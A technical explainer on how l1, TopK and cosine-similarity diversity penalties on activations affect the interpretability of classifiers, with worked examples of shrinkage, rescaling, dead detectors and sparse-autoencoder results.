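# Sparsity and diversity penalties on pattern-detector activations, and whether they make classifiers more interpretable

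## Pattern detectors, dense firing and redundancy

Sparsity and diversity penalties are extra terms in the training objective of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or reviews into classes. Researchers add them hoping to make the classifier's decisions easier to interpret. Both penalties act on pattern detectors, learned units inside the classifier whose outputs should each indicate how strongly one pattern, such as a red wing or the phrase "did not work", is present in the input. A sparsity penalty makes detectors respond more weakly and to fewer inputs, while a diversity penalty makes them differ from one another.

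### From detectors to a class score

A convolutional network, the standard design for images, slides small grids of weights called filters over a picture and computes how well each patch matches each filter. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier layers, so their filters can respond to larger patterns such as a beak. At the end, the network combines each filter's responses across the picture into one number, usually by averaging. The filter acts as a pattern detector, and this number is its activation for that picture. Most of these networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so activations are zero or positive. A detector fires when its activation is above zero, and its firing rate is the share of pictures on which it fires.

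What remains is arithmetic. The final layer, the readout, holds one weight for each pairing of a detector with a class. The score of class $k$ is the weighted sum of the activations,

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, a_j ,$$

usually plus a constant, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, cut networks in two at exactly this point, because people can inspect a linear sum directly and cannot do that with the layers below it. One of their networks was ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection. Its readout draws on 2,048 detectors for every class.

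Text classifiers can have the same structure. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) analyzes networks in which each word becomes a vector and a filter scores every run of two, three or four consecutive words. The network keeps only the filter's highest score in the text (max-pooling), applies ReLU, and passes the result to a linear readout. Each filter works as a phrase detector, and one can trace its activation to the phrase that produced it.

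### Reading one decision

Suppose a small classifier tells cardinals from blue jays using three detectors. A responds to a crest, B to red plumage and C to a blue wing. Pictures 1 and 2 show cardinals, and pictures 3 and 4 show jays, but the jay in picture 4 has its crest flattened. The activations over the four pictures are A = (1,1,1,0), B = (1,1,0,0) and C = (0,0,1,1). The readout weights on A, B and C are 1, 2 and −1 for "cardinal" and 0, −1 and 2 for "jay".

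| Picture | A (crest) | B (red) | C (blue wing) | Cardinal score | Jay score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cardinal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 2, cardinal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 3, jay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4, jay | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The first decision can be explained in one sentence: the cardinal score is 3, with 2 from red plumage and 1 from the crest. Anyone can check this against the picture and see what would have changed the outcome.

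A classifier is already harder to interpret with ten detectors. Jacovi and colleagues show the full calculation for a ten-filter network scoring a review that praises an electronics product's fit and protection. The word scores they list add up to more than zero for every filter, and six of the ten filters count towards "negative", although the review contains nothing negative. Max-pooling returns the best match even when that match is poor, so a filter for complaints returns "looking and offers". The fragment ". very well" is the top match for both a positive filter and a negative one. Jacovi and colleagues then set a minimum value for each filter and zeroed everything below it. On a set of film reviews, this removed about 44% of the pooled values and accuracy rose slightly, which means that much of what an unfiltered explanation would have listed was noise.

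People start to lose track of an explanation when it has a few dozen terms. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) show an explanation of why a network labelled a scene "bedroom". It is a sum of 37 weighted concepts, starting with bed (+4.2) and coffee table (−1.5) and ending with small weights such as −0.1 for spotlight and flower. They asked 125 people to pick out the listed concepts in pictures. Participants recognised 72% of them when the explanation had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32, and most wanted no more than 32. The practical limit is probably lower for learned detectors because, unlike these concepts, they have no names until somebody works them out.

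When a readout uses 2,048 detectors per class, people can do little better than guess what the network will do. Wong and colleagues showed people five of the detectors that such a readout used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and asked which of three images the network would score highest for that class. People were right 36% of the time, against 33% by chance. When the readout was replaced with a sparse one, fitted to the same detectors with most weights at zero, people were right 63% of the time. On ImageNet, about 20 detectors per class are nearly enough. This is decent evidence that using too many detectors can by itself make an explanation useless. It is not yet evidence for activation penalties, because the sparse readout changed which detectors count but didn't change the detectors themselves or how often they fire.

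Duplicate detectors cause a different problem. If we replace detector B with ten near-copies, each with a cardinal weight of 0.2, the score of picture 1 is still 3, but the explanation now has eleven lines, and ten of them are for the same red plumage. Deleting any one copy lowers the score only to 2.8, so each looks unimportant even though the red plumage decides the classification. Something similar happened in a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. When Wong and colleagues kept only the five detectors with the largest weights, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 53.1%, barely above chance. When they kept everything except those five, it was 91.3%, so a reader who studied only those five would learn very little about how the network classifies text.

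### Why training for accuracy does not prevent this

Training adjusts all the weights of a network to lower a number called the training loss. For classifiers, this is normally the cross-entropy. The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct class. On picture 1, the scores 3 and −1 give "cardinal" a probability of 0.98, so the loss is about 0.02. The activations affect the loss only through the scores, so two sets of detectors that produce the same scores have the same loss, even if one set is much easier to interpret.

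Such sets are easy to construct. Replacing detector A with a detector A′ that fires only on picture 3 (a crest on a bird that is not red) and raising B's cardinal weight from 2 to 3 leaves every score in the table unchanged. So does keeping A, replacing C with a detector C′ that fires on all four pictures because it responds to any strongly coloured bird, and setting B's weights to 3 for "cardinal" and −3 for "jay". The three sets fire five, seven and nine times over the four pictures but have the same cross-entropy.

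Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out that if a linear function maps a set of activations to some output, another linear function maps any invertible linear recombination of those activations to the same output, though the recombination may be much more or less sparse. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers two models that agree exactly on every output probability. If they also meet a diversity condition, their internal representations are guaranteed to match, but only up to such a recombination. Real training constrains representations even less, because the guarantee can fail when the probabilities are merely close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have dissimilar representations.

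So accuracy does not select for readable detectors, and in one respect it may select against them. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) took a wide image network with 512 units in its last hidden layer, kept a random subset of those units and set the rest to zero, without retraining. Around 100 units were enough to classify nearly all of the training pictures correctly. Any random subset larger than that behaved like a copy of the whole layer plus independent noise. The readout in effect averages over these copies, which partly cancels the noise, so test error kept falling as the layer grew. Doimo and colleagues saw this only in networks trained with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) until the training error reached zero. Those are ordinary conditions, though, so removing copies may reduce accuracy.

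### Three faults that are easy to confuse

**Dense firing** means that many detectors are active on each input. It is measured for one input across all detectors, whereas the firing rate is measured for one detector across all inputs. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* (2015) distinguishes these properties as sparsity and selectivity, respectively. Their averages are equal if each detector is counted only as firing or not firing. In the bird example, a detector fires on 7/12 of the pictures on average, and a picture activates 7/12 of the detectors on average. The distributions around those averages can be very different. For example, if a hundred detectors all fire on the same 5% of pictures, each has a low firing rate, but each of those pictures activates all hundred.

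Many activations are zero even without a sparsity penalty. In a network with random weights, about half of all ReLU outputs are above zero, and *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that ordinary training greatly lowers that share in transformers, the design behind current language models. Convolutional networks also become sparse, though less so; *Compressing DMA Engine* (2017) measured an average of 62% zeros in them. But these counts treat every position in a picture separately. A filter that outputs zero at 95% of positions still has a positive average if it responds anywhere, so the readout can receive dense activations even when the inner layers are mostly zeros.

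A dead detector, at the other extreme, never or almost never fires, so it adds a unit to the network but contributes little or nothing to its decisions. Dead detectors occur even without a sparsity or diversity penalty. *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016) notes both dead filters and very similar ones in AlexNet, the 2012 network that popularized deep learning for images.

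**Redundancy** is the degree to which different detectors respond to the same pattern. Detectors A and B overlap because B never fires without A, but they are not copies, since A fires without B on picture 3. *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks* (Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada, 2019) counted redundant detectors by clustering those that point in nearly the same direction, and found that the network's size and activation function mattered most. Doimo and colleagues describe copied groups of about a hundred units. Two such groups can carry the same information even when no single unit in one matches a unit in the other, so a measure that compares detectors pair by pair could miss this redundancy.

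Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a unit **polysemantic** if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing its activation affects the network's behaviour on both. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Dreyer and colleagues' finding that, in the layer of ResNet-50 just before the readout, one unit responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. The usual explanation is superposition, which Zhao (2026) describes in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A network can represent more patterns than it has units by letting patterns share them, and sharing causes the least trouble for rare patterns because they seldom occur together. Polysemanticity seems to worsen towards the readout, which is where explanations start. *Disentangling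 Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found clearly more of it in the deeper of two stages of an image network.

Any of these faults can occur without the others. Detectors for sky, grass and feathers may all fire on most bird photographs, yet be distinct and each respond to only one thing. The lipstick-and-boar unit may fire on one picture in a thousand and have no duplicate. Polysemanticity is also the only one of the three that can't be detected from the activations alone. Suppose detector A fired on picture 3 because of a pine cone next to the jay. Its activations would still be (1,1,1,0), so any penalty computed only from them would be the same. Detecting polysemanticity requires examining the pictures, and the interpretability scores in later sections use various ways of doing this.

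### From sparse coding to a penalised classifier

The idea of penalising activity comes from neuroscience. Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons represent the world accurately with as few active cells as possible. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) traces this hypothesis into later models of vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field turned Barlow's hypothesis into an optimisation problem in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They trained 192 units to rebuild small patches of nature photographs, minimising the squared reconstruction error plus a constant λ times a cost on activity. One version of the cost was the sum of the absolute values of the activities. Most units became detectors for edges at a particular place and angle, much like cells in the primary visual cortex. Diversity penalties also have a precursor in this field. Földiák showed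 in 1990 that a network can learn a sparse code with uncorrelated parts if the connections between units that fire together become inhibitory. Barez and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders, now a common tool for analysing language models, descend from the same work.

A penalised classifier keeps this recipe but replaces the reconstruction error with the classification loss:

$$\text{training loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}.$$

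*Elite BackProp* (Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, 2021), for example, trains a classifier on ordinary cross-entropy plus λ times a penalty on filters that fire for the wrong classes. When λ is zero, the classifier trains as usual. As λ grows, training gives up more accuracy for a lower penalty.

Foldiak and Endres observe that penalizing each unit's activity does not by itself guarantee a sparse code, because perfectly correlated units can satisfy the penalty. The requirement to reconstruct the input accurately makes the units differ. A classifier only has to separate its classes, which is a much weaker requirement, so its detectors can discard or merge anything that does not help with that. The clean edge detectors of 1996 therefore do not guarantee clean detectors in a classifier, and the case for the penalties has to rest on experiments with classifiers. Those experiments need to measure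 how much easier the detectors and decisions become to interpret, using both computed scores and tests with people, and how much accuracy the classifier loses.

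## How an l1 penalty on activations works

The usual sparsity penalty is the l1 norm of the activations, which is the sum of their absolute values. For a classifier with $N$ training inputs, the training loss becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\text{cross-entropy}_i + \lambda \sum_j |a_j(x_i)|\Big],$$

where $a_j(x_i)$ is the activation of detector $j$ on input $i$. Since activations are never negative here, the inner sum is just the total activation on that input. *FactorEngram* (2026) uses a loss of this form in a language model: the next-token prediction loss plus λ times the average l1 norm of the coefficients that the model retrieves from a memory. Some papers average over detectors where others sum, so a value of λ from one paper means little in another.

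In the bird example, the total activations on the four pictures are 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the penalty is their average, 1.75, before multiplying by λ. With λ = 0.01, it adds 0.0175 to a mean cross-entropy of 0.053. The alternative sets of detectors that produce identical scores have the same cross-entropy, but the penalty gives these sets different losses, so minimizing the loss favors the set with the smallest penalty. Swapping the crest detector A for A′, which fires only on the crested jay, lowers the penalty to 1.25. Swapping the blue-wing detector C for C′, which fires on every picture, raises it to 2.25.

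The penalty doesn't always favour the most readable detectors. A′ has the lowest penalty, but it doesn't fire on cardinals, which have crests, so anyone who took it for a crest detector would misread those pictures. Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders (separate networks trained to rebuild another model's activations from a few active units) call this feature absorption. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, summarises Chanin and colleagues' finding that a unit that seems to stand for one concept fails to fire on some inputs where the concept is present, because a more specific unit fires instead. The sparsity objective causes this whenever patterns form a hierarchy, as they do in the bird data, where every red bird has a crest. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that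 training can settle into such states when concepts are nested.

### A constant push towards zero

The derivative of λa is λ, whether a is 5 or 0.05, so gradient descent pushes a strongly active detector and a barely active one towards zero equally hard. A squared penalty, ½λa², has the derivative λa, which shrinks with the activation, so it produces many small activations and few exact zeros.

The detector's marginal help, the drop in cross-entropy per unit of extra activation, opposes the penalty's push toward zero. If the marginal help at zero activation is below λ, the best activation is zero. If it is above λ, the activation grows until the marginal help falls to λ.

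For a picture of a cardinal, the marginal help of detector $j$ is

$$(1-p)\,(w_{\text{cardinal},j} - w_{\text{jay},j}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to "cardinal". On picture 1, $1-p$ is 0.018. The weights of the crest detector differ by 1 and those of the red-plumage detector by 3, so their marginal help is 0.018 and 0.054. Now set λ = 0.03, keep the readout fixed and choose the best activations for this picture. The crest detector goes to zero and the red-plumage detector rises from 1 to about 1.53. Cross-entropy plus penalty falls from 0.078 to 0.056. The explanation of the decision is down to one line, and the line that survived is the one with the most effect on the scores per unit of activation.

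Because of the factor $1-p$, no detector helps much once the classifier is confident about a picture, so even a small λ can switch off detectors that only add to that confidence. When all detectors are off, both classes have a probability of one half and the most useful detector has a marginal help of 1.5, so any λ above 1.5 would keep every detector at zero on every picture.

Training a real network can't adjust each activation separately, because one set of weights produces a detector's activations on all inputs. The comparison between marginal help and λ therefore holds only in a weighted average over the inputs on which the detector fires. The penalty also doesn't remove duplicate detectors, because it is the same for two copies at half strength as for one at full strength.

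### Soft thresholding and shrinkage

The effect is easiest to see with a squared error in place of the cross-entropy. Suppose that a detector's ideal value for some input is $z$, and that missing it costs half the squared difference. The best activation minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-z)^2 + \lambda a \quad\text{with } a \ge 0.$$

Setting the derivative $a - z + \lambda$ to zero gives $a = z - \lambda$. If that is negative, the best allowed value is zero, so

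$$a = \max(0,\, z-\lambda).$$

This rule is called soft thresholding. With λ = 0.2, ideal values of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A ReLU detector can apply the rule by subtracting λ from its bias, the constant added before the ReLU. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) notes this equivalence.

The penalty is meant to produce the zero. The drop from 1.0 to 0.8 is a side effect called shrinkage, which leaves the remaining activations lower than they should be. Weak activations shrink proportionally more. The strongest activation was 2.5 times the next one before the penalty and is 4 times as large afterwards. Multiplying all the activations by a constant can't restore the original ratio, so a person comparing two activations in an explanation would underrate the weaker one.

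Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. With λ = 1 and a squared error without the factor ½, an autoencoder with a single unit outputs ½ where the right answer is 1. In the autoencoders they trained, shrinkage got worse as λ grew.

Bal measured this shrinkage directly, using a test from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). He trained sparse autoencoders on a small synthetic model, recorded which units were active for 5,000 new inputs, and then refitted only the sizes of those activations to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The activations rose by 22.5% on average in the l1 autoencoder, and fell by 0.05% in one that limited the number of active units without a penalty. The consistent upward correction in the l1 autoencoder is evidence of shrinkage. An imperfect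 fit alone is not, because refitting reduced the reconstruction error in both autoencoders, by 91% with the l1 penalty and 65% without it.

Refitting the activation sizes after training solves only part of the problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this on autoencoders trained with an l1 penalty, and it recovered a small part of the improvement they got from a redesigned autoencoder. The l1 penalty had evidently also led training to worse detectors, and correcting their outputs can't fix that.

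### The rescaling loophole

A classifier has no ideal value $z$ for an activation. It only needs the right scores, and its readout can make up for weak activations with larger weights. Taken to the extreme, this defeats the penalty. Divide every activation by a number $c$ and multiply every readout weight by $c$:

$$\sum_j (c\,w_{kj})\,\frac{a_j}{c} = \sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j .$$

Every score stays the same and the penalty falls by a factor of $c$. With $c = 10$, the bird detectors output 0.1 where they used to output 1, the weights 1, 2 and −1 become 10, 20 and −10, and the penalty drops from 1.75 to 0.175. Each detector still fires on the same pictures, so the activations are no sparser. Because $c$ has no upper limit, the penalty can get arbitrarily close to zero this way.

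Dividing a detector's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ divides its activation by $c$, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states this as an exact symmetry, with a separate scale for each hidden unit.

One remedy is to fix the length of each unit's outgoing weights at 1, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues do and as is common for sparse autoencoders. In a classifier, this means fixing the length of each detector's column of readout weights. Multiplying each activation by the length of that column inside the penalty also works, because rescaling leaves the product unchanged.

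The other remedy is weight decay, which adds a constant μ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Multiplying the readout weights by $c$ multiplies their share of this cost by $c^2$, so a large $c$ no longer pays. In the bird example the squared readout weights add up to 11. Leaving aside the detectors' own incoming weights, the part of the loss that depends on $c$ is

$$\frac{1.75\,\lambda}{c} + 11\,\mu\,c^2 .$$

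With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001, this is smallest at $c \approx 2$. Weight decay therefore limits the rescaling but doesn't eliminate it. The activations are half as large as they would be without rescaling, and just as dense. The effect of λ also depends on μ. With the detectors and μ unchanged, raising λ eightfold doubles the best $c$, so the penalty on a given pattern of firing rises only fourfold.

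*Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) notes that the weight-decay term grows without bound as one layer is scaled up, even if another layer is scaled down to match. Weight decay discourages this rescaling less when the penalised detectors are several layers before the readout. To offset activations that are eight times smaller, a single readout layer needs weights eight times larger, which multiplies its weight-decay term by 64. Three later layers could instead each double their weights, which multiplies each layer's term by only four. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) finds that shifting scale between layers in this way weakens weight decay more in deeper networks. It is therefore safer to penalise the activations just before the readout than to penalise activations many layers earlier and rely on weight decay to prevent rescaling.

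With weight decay, the penalty can do far more than rescale activations. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) added an l1 term to the cross-entropy loss of language models, which are classifiers in the sense that they pick the next token from a fixed vocabulary. In their model with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the average number of active hidden units per token from 911 to 29, out of 5,632 in each feed-forward block. Rescaling alone would have left the count at 911. Mean accuracy on seven tasks went from 46.4% to 46.2%, and cross-entropy rose from 2.255 to 2.297. Their aim was speed, so the result is evidence that l1 can produce real sparsity with little loss in performance, but it provides little evidence about whether the remaining units are easier to interpret.

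### How detectors die

When a ReLU's input is negative on a training example, its derivative is zero, so neither the classification loss nor the penalty on that example changes the detector. If the ReLU's input is negative on every training example, the detector is dead, and training can't revive it unless changes in earlier layers happen to push that input back above zero.

The l1 penalty pushes detectors towards never firing. Averaged over inputs, its derivative with respect to a detector's bias is λ times the firing rate, so the penalty lowers the bias as long as the detector fires at all. Take a detector whose ReLU receives 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5 on four pictures, and suppose it contributes nothing to the task yet. It fires on two pictures at first, and on one once the bias has dropped by 0.1. Once the bias has dropped by 0.3, it fires on none, and no gradient remains to make it fire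 again.

Detectors are most likely to die early in training. How much a small increase in a detector's activation lowers the classification loss depends on the readout weights, which start out small, but the penalty applies at full strength from the first step. A detector that would have become useful can die before the readout has learned to use it. Many researchers therefore start with λ at zero or a low value and raise it later.

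Even when λ rises gradually, an l1 penalty can leave most of a network's units dead if nobody checks for them. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) reports on a network with 8,192 units in which λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 over 50 rounds of training. On dSprites, a set of pictures of simple shapes, 41.7% of the units died. On Shapes3D, a similar set with three-dimensional scenes, 90.6% died and only 86 units specialised in anything. A version without the penalty that kept a fixed share of its units active had 34.4% dead units on dSprites and 328 specialised units on Shapes3D. The comparison is uneven because the l1 networks ended with more than 99% of activations at zero and the others with 90%, and it comes from a single random starting point.

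Cetin and colleagues tested two remedies on their language model. Giving the dead units new starting weights during training raised mean accuracy from 46.2% to 46.6%, while the average number of active units stayed at 29. Phasing in a λ 15 times as large left 108 units active, with 45.9% accuracy. These differences are small enough that they could be noise, but they suggest that reviving units does not reduce accuracy.

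Dead detectors can also make the remaining ones harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues construct a case with two patterns and two units, in which one unit responds to both patterns and the other is dead. The output for either pattern is then an equal mixture of the two, which is wrong, but all gradients are zero, so training stops. The active unit is polysemantic because it also responds to the pattern the dead unit should detect.

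### Activations, weights and masks

Papers use "l1 penalty" and "sparse" for several things that affect an explanation differently. An l1 penalty on the readout weights sets many $w_{kj}$ to zero, which gives a sparse readout like those of Wong and colleagues. Each class then uses the same subset of detectors for every input.

An l1 penalty on activations changes when the detectors fire, and the set of active detectors can differ from one input to the next. A detector adds a line to an explanation only if its activation and its weight are both non-zero, so penalizing either one shortens explanations. In the bird classifier, a weight of 0 from the crest to "cardinal" would remove the crest from the "cardinal" score for every picture, while a crest activation of 0 on picture 1 would remove it only from the decision on that picture.

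Using both penalties also prevents the network from lowering the total penalty indefinitely by rescaling, even without weight decay. Dividing activations by $c$ lowers the activation penalty but raises the weight penalty by a factor of $c$, so their sum has a minimum at a moderate $c$.

An l1 penalty can also apply to a mask over the input. A researcher takes a trained classifier and looks for the smallest part of a picture that preserves its decision, using the penalty to keep the mask small. This explains one decision and leaves the classifier unchanged. An l1 penalty on maps of the evidence for each class falls between penalties on activations and penalties on input masks. One classifier for eye disease uses such a penalty during training.

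### TopK and target firing rates

TopK uses no penalty. For each input, it keeps the K largest activations at full size and sets the rest to zero, so the user chooses the number of active detectors directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. JumpReLU instead keeps any value above a threshold θ at full size and sets everything below it to zero. The table applies these rules to the three ideal values used above.

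| Rule | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Squared penalty ½λa², λ = 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues works like JumpReLU. One part determines whether a unit fires and another determines how strongly, and the l1 penalty applies only to the first part. At many of the places they tested in language models, the gated autoencoder needed half as many active units as an l1 autoencoder for comparable accuracy.

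Bal compared TopK with l1 on a synthetic model whose true patterns he knew. With about four active units per input, TopK recovered all 22 of the patterns that the model represented well, and l1 recovered 77% of them. With around ten active units, TopK's reconstruction error was several times lower, but both methods recovered under a third of the patterns. "Recovered" here means only that a unit's outgoing weights point in the right direction. For two of TopK's 22 successes, the matching unit never fired when the pattern was present.

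Units can die under TopK, just as under l1, because a unit that never makes the top K gets no gradient. The usual remedy for autoencoders is an extra loss that trains dead units to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. A classifier doesn't reconstruct its input, so it would need a different remedy, such as giving dead detectors new starting weights.

K is also the same for every input, whereas an l1 penalty lets the number of active units vary. Cetin and colleagues found that it varied widely in their language model. Fragments of web addresses, which make the next token easy to predict, activated the fewest units, and informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. A few tokens activated several hundred units even at the highest λ. If some pictures are simple and others aren't, a fixed K will make the explanations too long for the simple ones or too short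 for the others.

Another option is a penalty that pushes each detector towards a target firing rate. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, describes versions for units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They compare a unit's average output $\bar h$ with a target ρ, for instance 0.05, using either the squared difference or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

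$$\rho \log\frac{\rho}{\bar h} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\bar h}.$$

For ρ = 0.05 this is 0 when the average output is 0.05, about 0.49 when it is 0.5 and about 0.04 when it is 0.01. Unlike l1, it pushes a nearly silent unit back up, which protects it from dying as long as some gradient still reaches it. (A ReLU detector that is already dead gets none.)

This penalty's weakness is that real patterns occur at different rates. If half of the pictures show cardinals, a red-plumage detector that is either on or off must miss nine cardinals in ten to meet a 5% target. The target also doesn't guarantee short explanations, because detectors that meet it can all fire on the same pictures. Neither this penalty nor plain l1 depends on the input's class, whereas the penalty of Kasioumis and colleagues does.

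### Adding an l1 term to TopK

An l1 penalty can work together with TopK, which was meant to replace it. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 units on the outputs of three frozen image models: CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled pictures (ViT). They used photos from ImageNet and Open Images and set K to 32, 64 or 128, which gave 18 combinations of model, dataset and K.

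Their idea was to penalise the activations that TopK throws away. If $S_i$ is the set of K units selected for input $i$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of units selected for at least one input in the current training batch, the off-support l1 penalty is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j \in \mathcal{A},\; j \notin S_i} a_j(x_i).$$

Suppose three units in $\mathcal{A}$ have activations of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 on an image, and K = 1. TopK keeps the 1.0, and the penalty is the sum of the other two, 0.5. The reconstruction uses only the 1.0, which isn't penalized, so there is no direct shrinkage. The penalty changes the weights behind the other two units, making them less responsive to this kind of image and less likely to be in the top K on a similar one. This should leave each unit with a more uniform set of images.

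Restricting the penalty to $\mathcal{A}$ matters a great deal because a unit outside it gets no gradient from the reconstruction, so a penalty could only push it down. To check this, Jacquier and colleagues repeated all 18 runs with the penalty on every unselected unit. For CLIP on Open Images with K = 32, the number of dead units rose from 40 to 2,514, almost a third of the total. For ViT on the same photos, it rose from 12 to 2,426. The increase was much smaller at K = 128, where more units get selected, and for ViT on ImageNet there was none at K = 64 or 128. They used only one random seed, but the largest increases are far too big to be explained by the choice of seed. This check is the clearest demonstration that an l1 penalty kills units only where no gradient from the task opposes it.

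They also tested a full l1 penalty, which covers the selected units as well. On Open Images with K = 64, it damaged the reconstruction much faster than the off-support penalty as λ grew, and its best monosemanticity score was lower. Most of the harm thus comes from penalising activations used in the reconstruction, as expected from the analysis of shrinkage.

The monosemanticity score is a form of clarity. It averages the similarity between pairs of images that activate a unit, giving more weight to strong activations. The off-support penalty raised the mean score in all 18 combinations, while the share of variance that the autoencoder reconstructed fell by 0.001 at most. The gains were very uneven:

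| Image model (ImageNet, K = 32) | Score, TopK alone | Score, with off-support l1 | Class purity, TopK alone | Class purity, with off-support l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.220 | 0.278 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.285 | 0.310 |
| ViT | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.244 | 0.384 |

Class purity is the share of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common class. It is the more convincing of the two measures because Jacquier and colleagues chose λ to maximise the monosemanticity score on a separate set of images, without using the class labels. The scores also rose when they tested the autoencoders on the photo collection they hadn't trained on. Even after the largest improvement, most of the images that activate a typical unit come from outside its most common class. That doesn't necessarily make the unit confusing, since a good dog detector would fire on dozens of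 ImageNet breeds, but nobody rated the units to check.

Jacquier and colleagues also tested a penalty on the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Shrinking all activations by the same factor doesn't lower this ratio. Its square is roughly the number of active units. For picture 1 in the bird example, with activations 1, 1 and 0, it is exactly 2. The ratio penalty raised monosemanticity less than the off-support penalty did and tended to produce more dead units, but it concentrated more of the useful information in the strongest activations. To measure this, the researchers trained linear readouts to classify ImageNet photos from only the strongest few units for each photo. Averaged over readouts using 1 to 32 units, accuracy for CLIP with K = 64 rose from 60% to 73% with the penalty. With 32 units, it was 80.9% without the penalty and 81.5% with it,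 so the gain came almost entirely from readouts that used fewer units.

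## How a cosine-similarity penalty on activations works

An l1 penalty leaves duplicate detectors in place, so a diversity penalty discourages them by comparing detectors with one another, usually by cosine similarity. The survey *Diversity in Machine Learning* (2018) describes cosine similarity as the most common choice when similarity should not depend on scale.

To compute it, we run a batch of $N$ inputs through the classifier and write each detector's activations as a vector of $N$ numbers, $\mathbf{a}_j = (a_j(x_1), \dots, a_j(x_N))$. The cosine of two detectors is

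$$\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{a}_j)=\frac{\sum_n a_i(x_n)\,a_j(x_n)}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{a}_j\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the l2 norm, the length of the vector. With $m$ detectors, the penalty is the average over all pairs,

$$D=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{a}_j),$$

and training adds λD to the classification loss.

In the bird example, the crest detector A = (1,1,1,0) and the red-plumage detector B = (1,1,0,0) both fire on pictures 1 and 2. Their dot product is 2 and their lengths are √3 and √2, so their cosine is 2/√6 ≈ 0.82. A and the blue-wing detector C = (0,0,1,1) both fire only on picture 3, so their cosine is 1/√6 ≈ 0.41. B and C never fire together, so their cosine is 0. The average of the three cosines is 0.41.

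Replacing B with two half-strength copies leaves the l1 penalty at 1.75 but raises the cosine penalty from 0.41 to 0.51, because the cosine between the copies is 1. The two penalties rank the alternative sets of detectors the same way. The average cosine is 0.24 with A′, which fires only on the crested jay, and 0.80 with C′, which fires on every picture, so the cosine penalty is also lowest with the misleading detector A′.

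### What the gradient does

For two activation vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ with cosine $c$, the gradient with respect to $\mathbf{u}$ is

$$\frac{\partial \cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})}{\partial \mathbf{u}}=\frac{1}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}\left(\hat{\mathbf{v}}-c\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}\right),$$

where the hats mark vectors rescaled to length 1. The bracket is the part of $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$, and gradient descent moves $\mathbf{u}$ away from it. In practice, this lowers a detector's activation on inputs where the other detector is relatively strong and raises it on inputs where it fires without the other.

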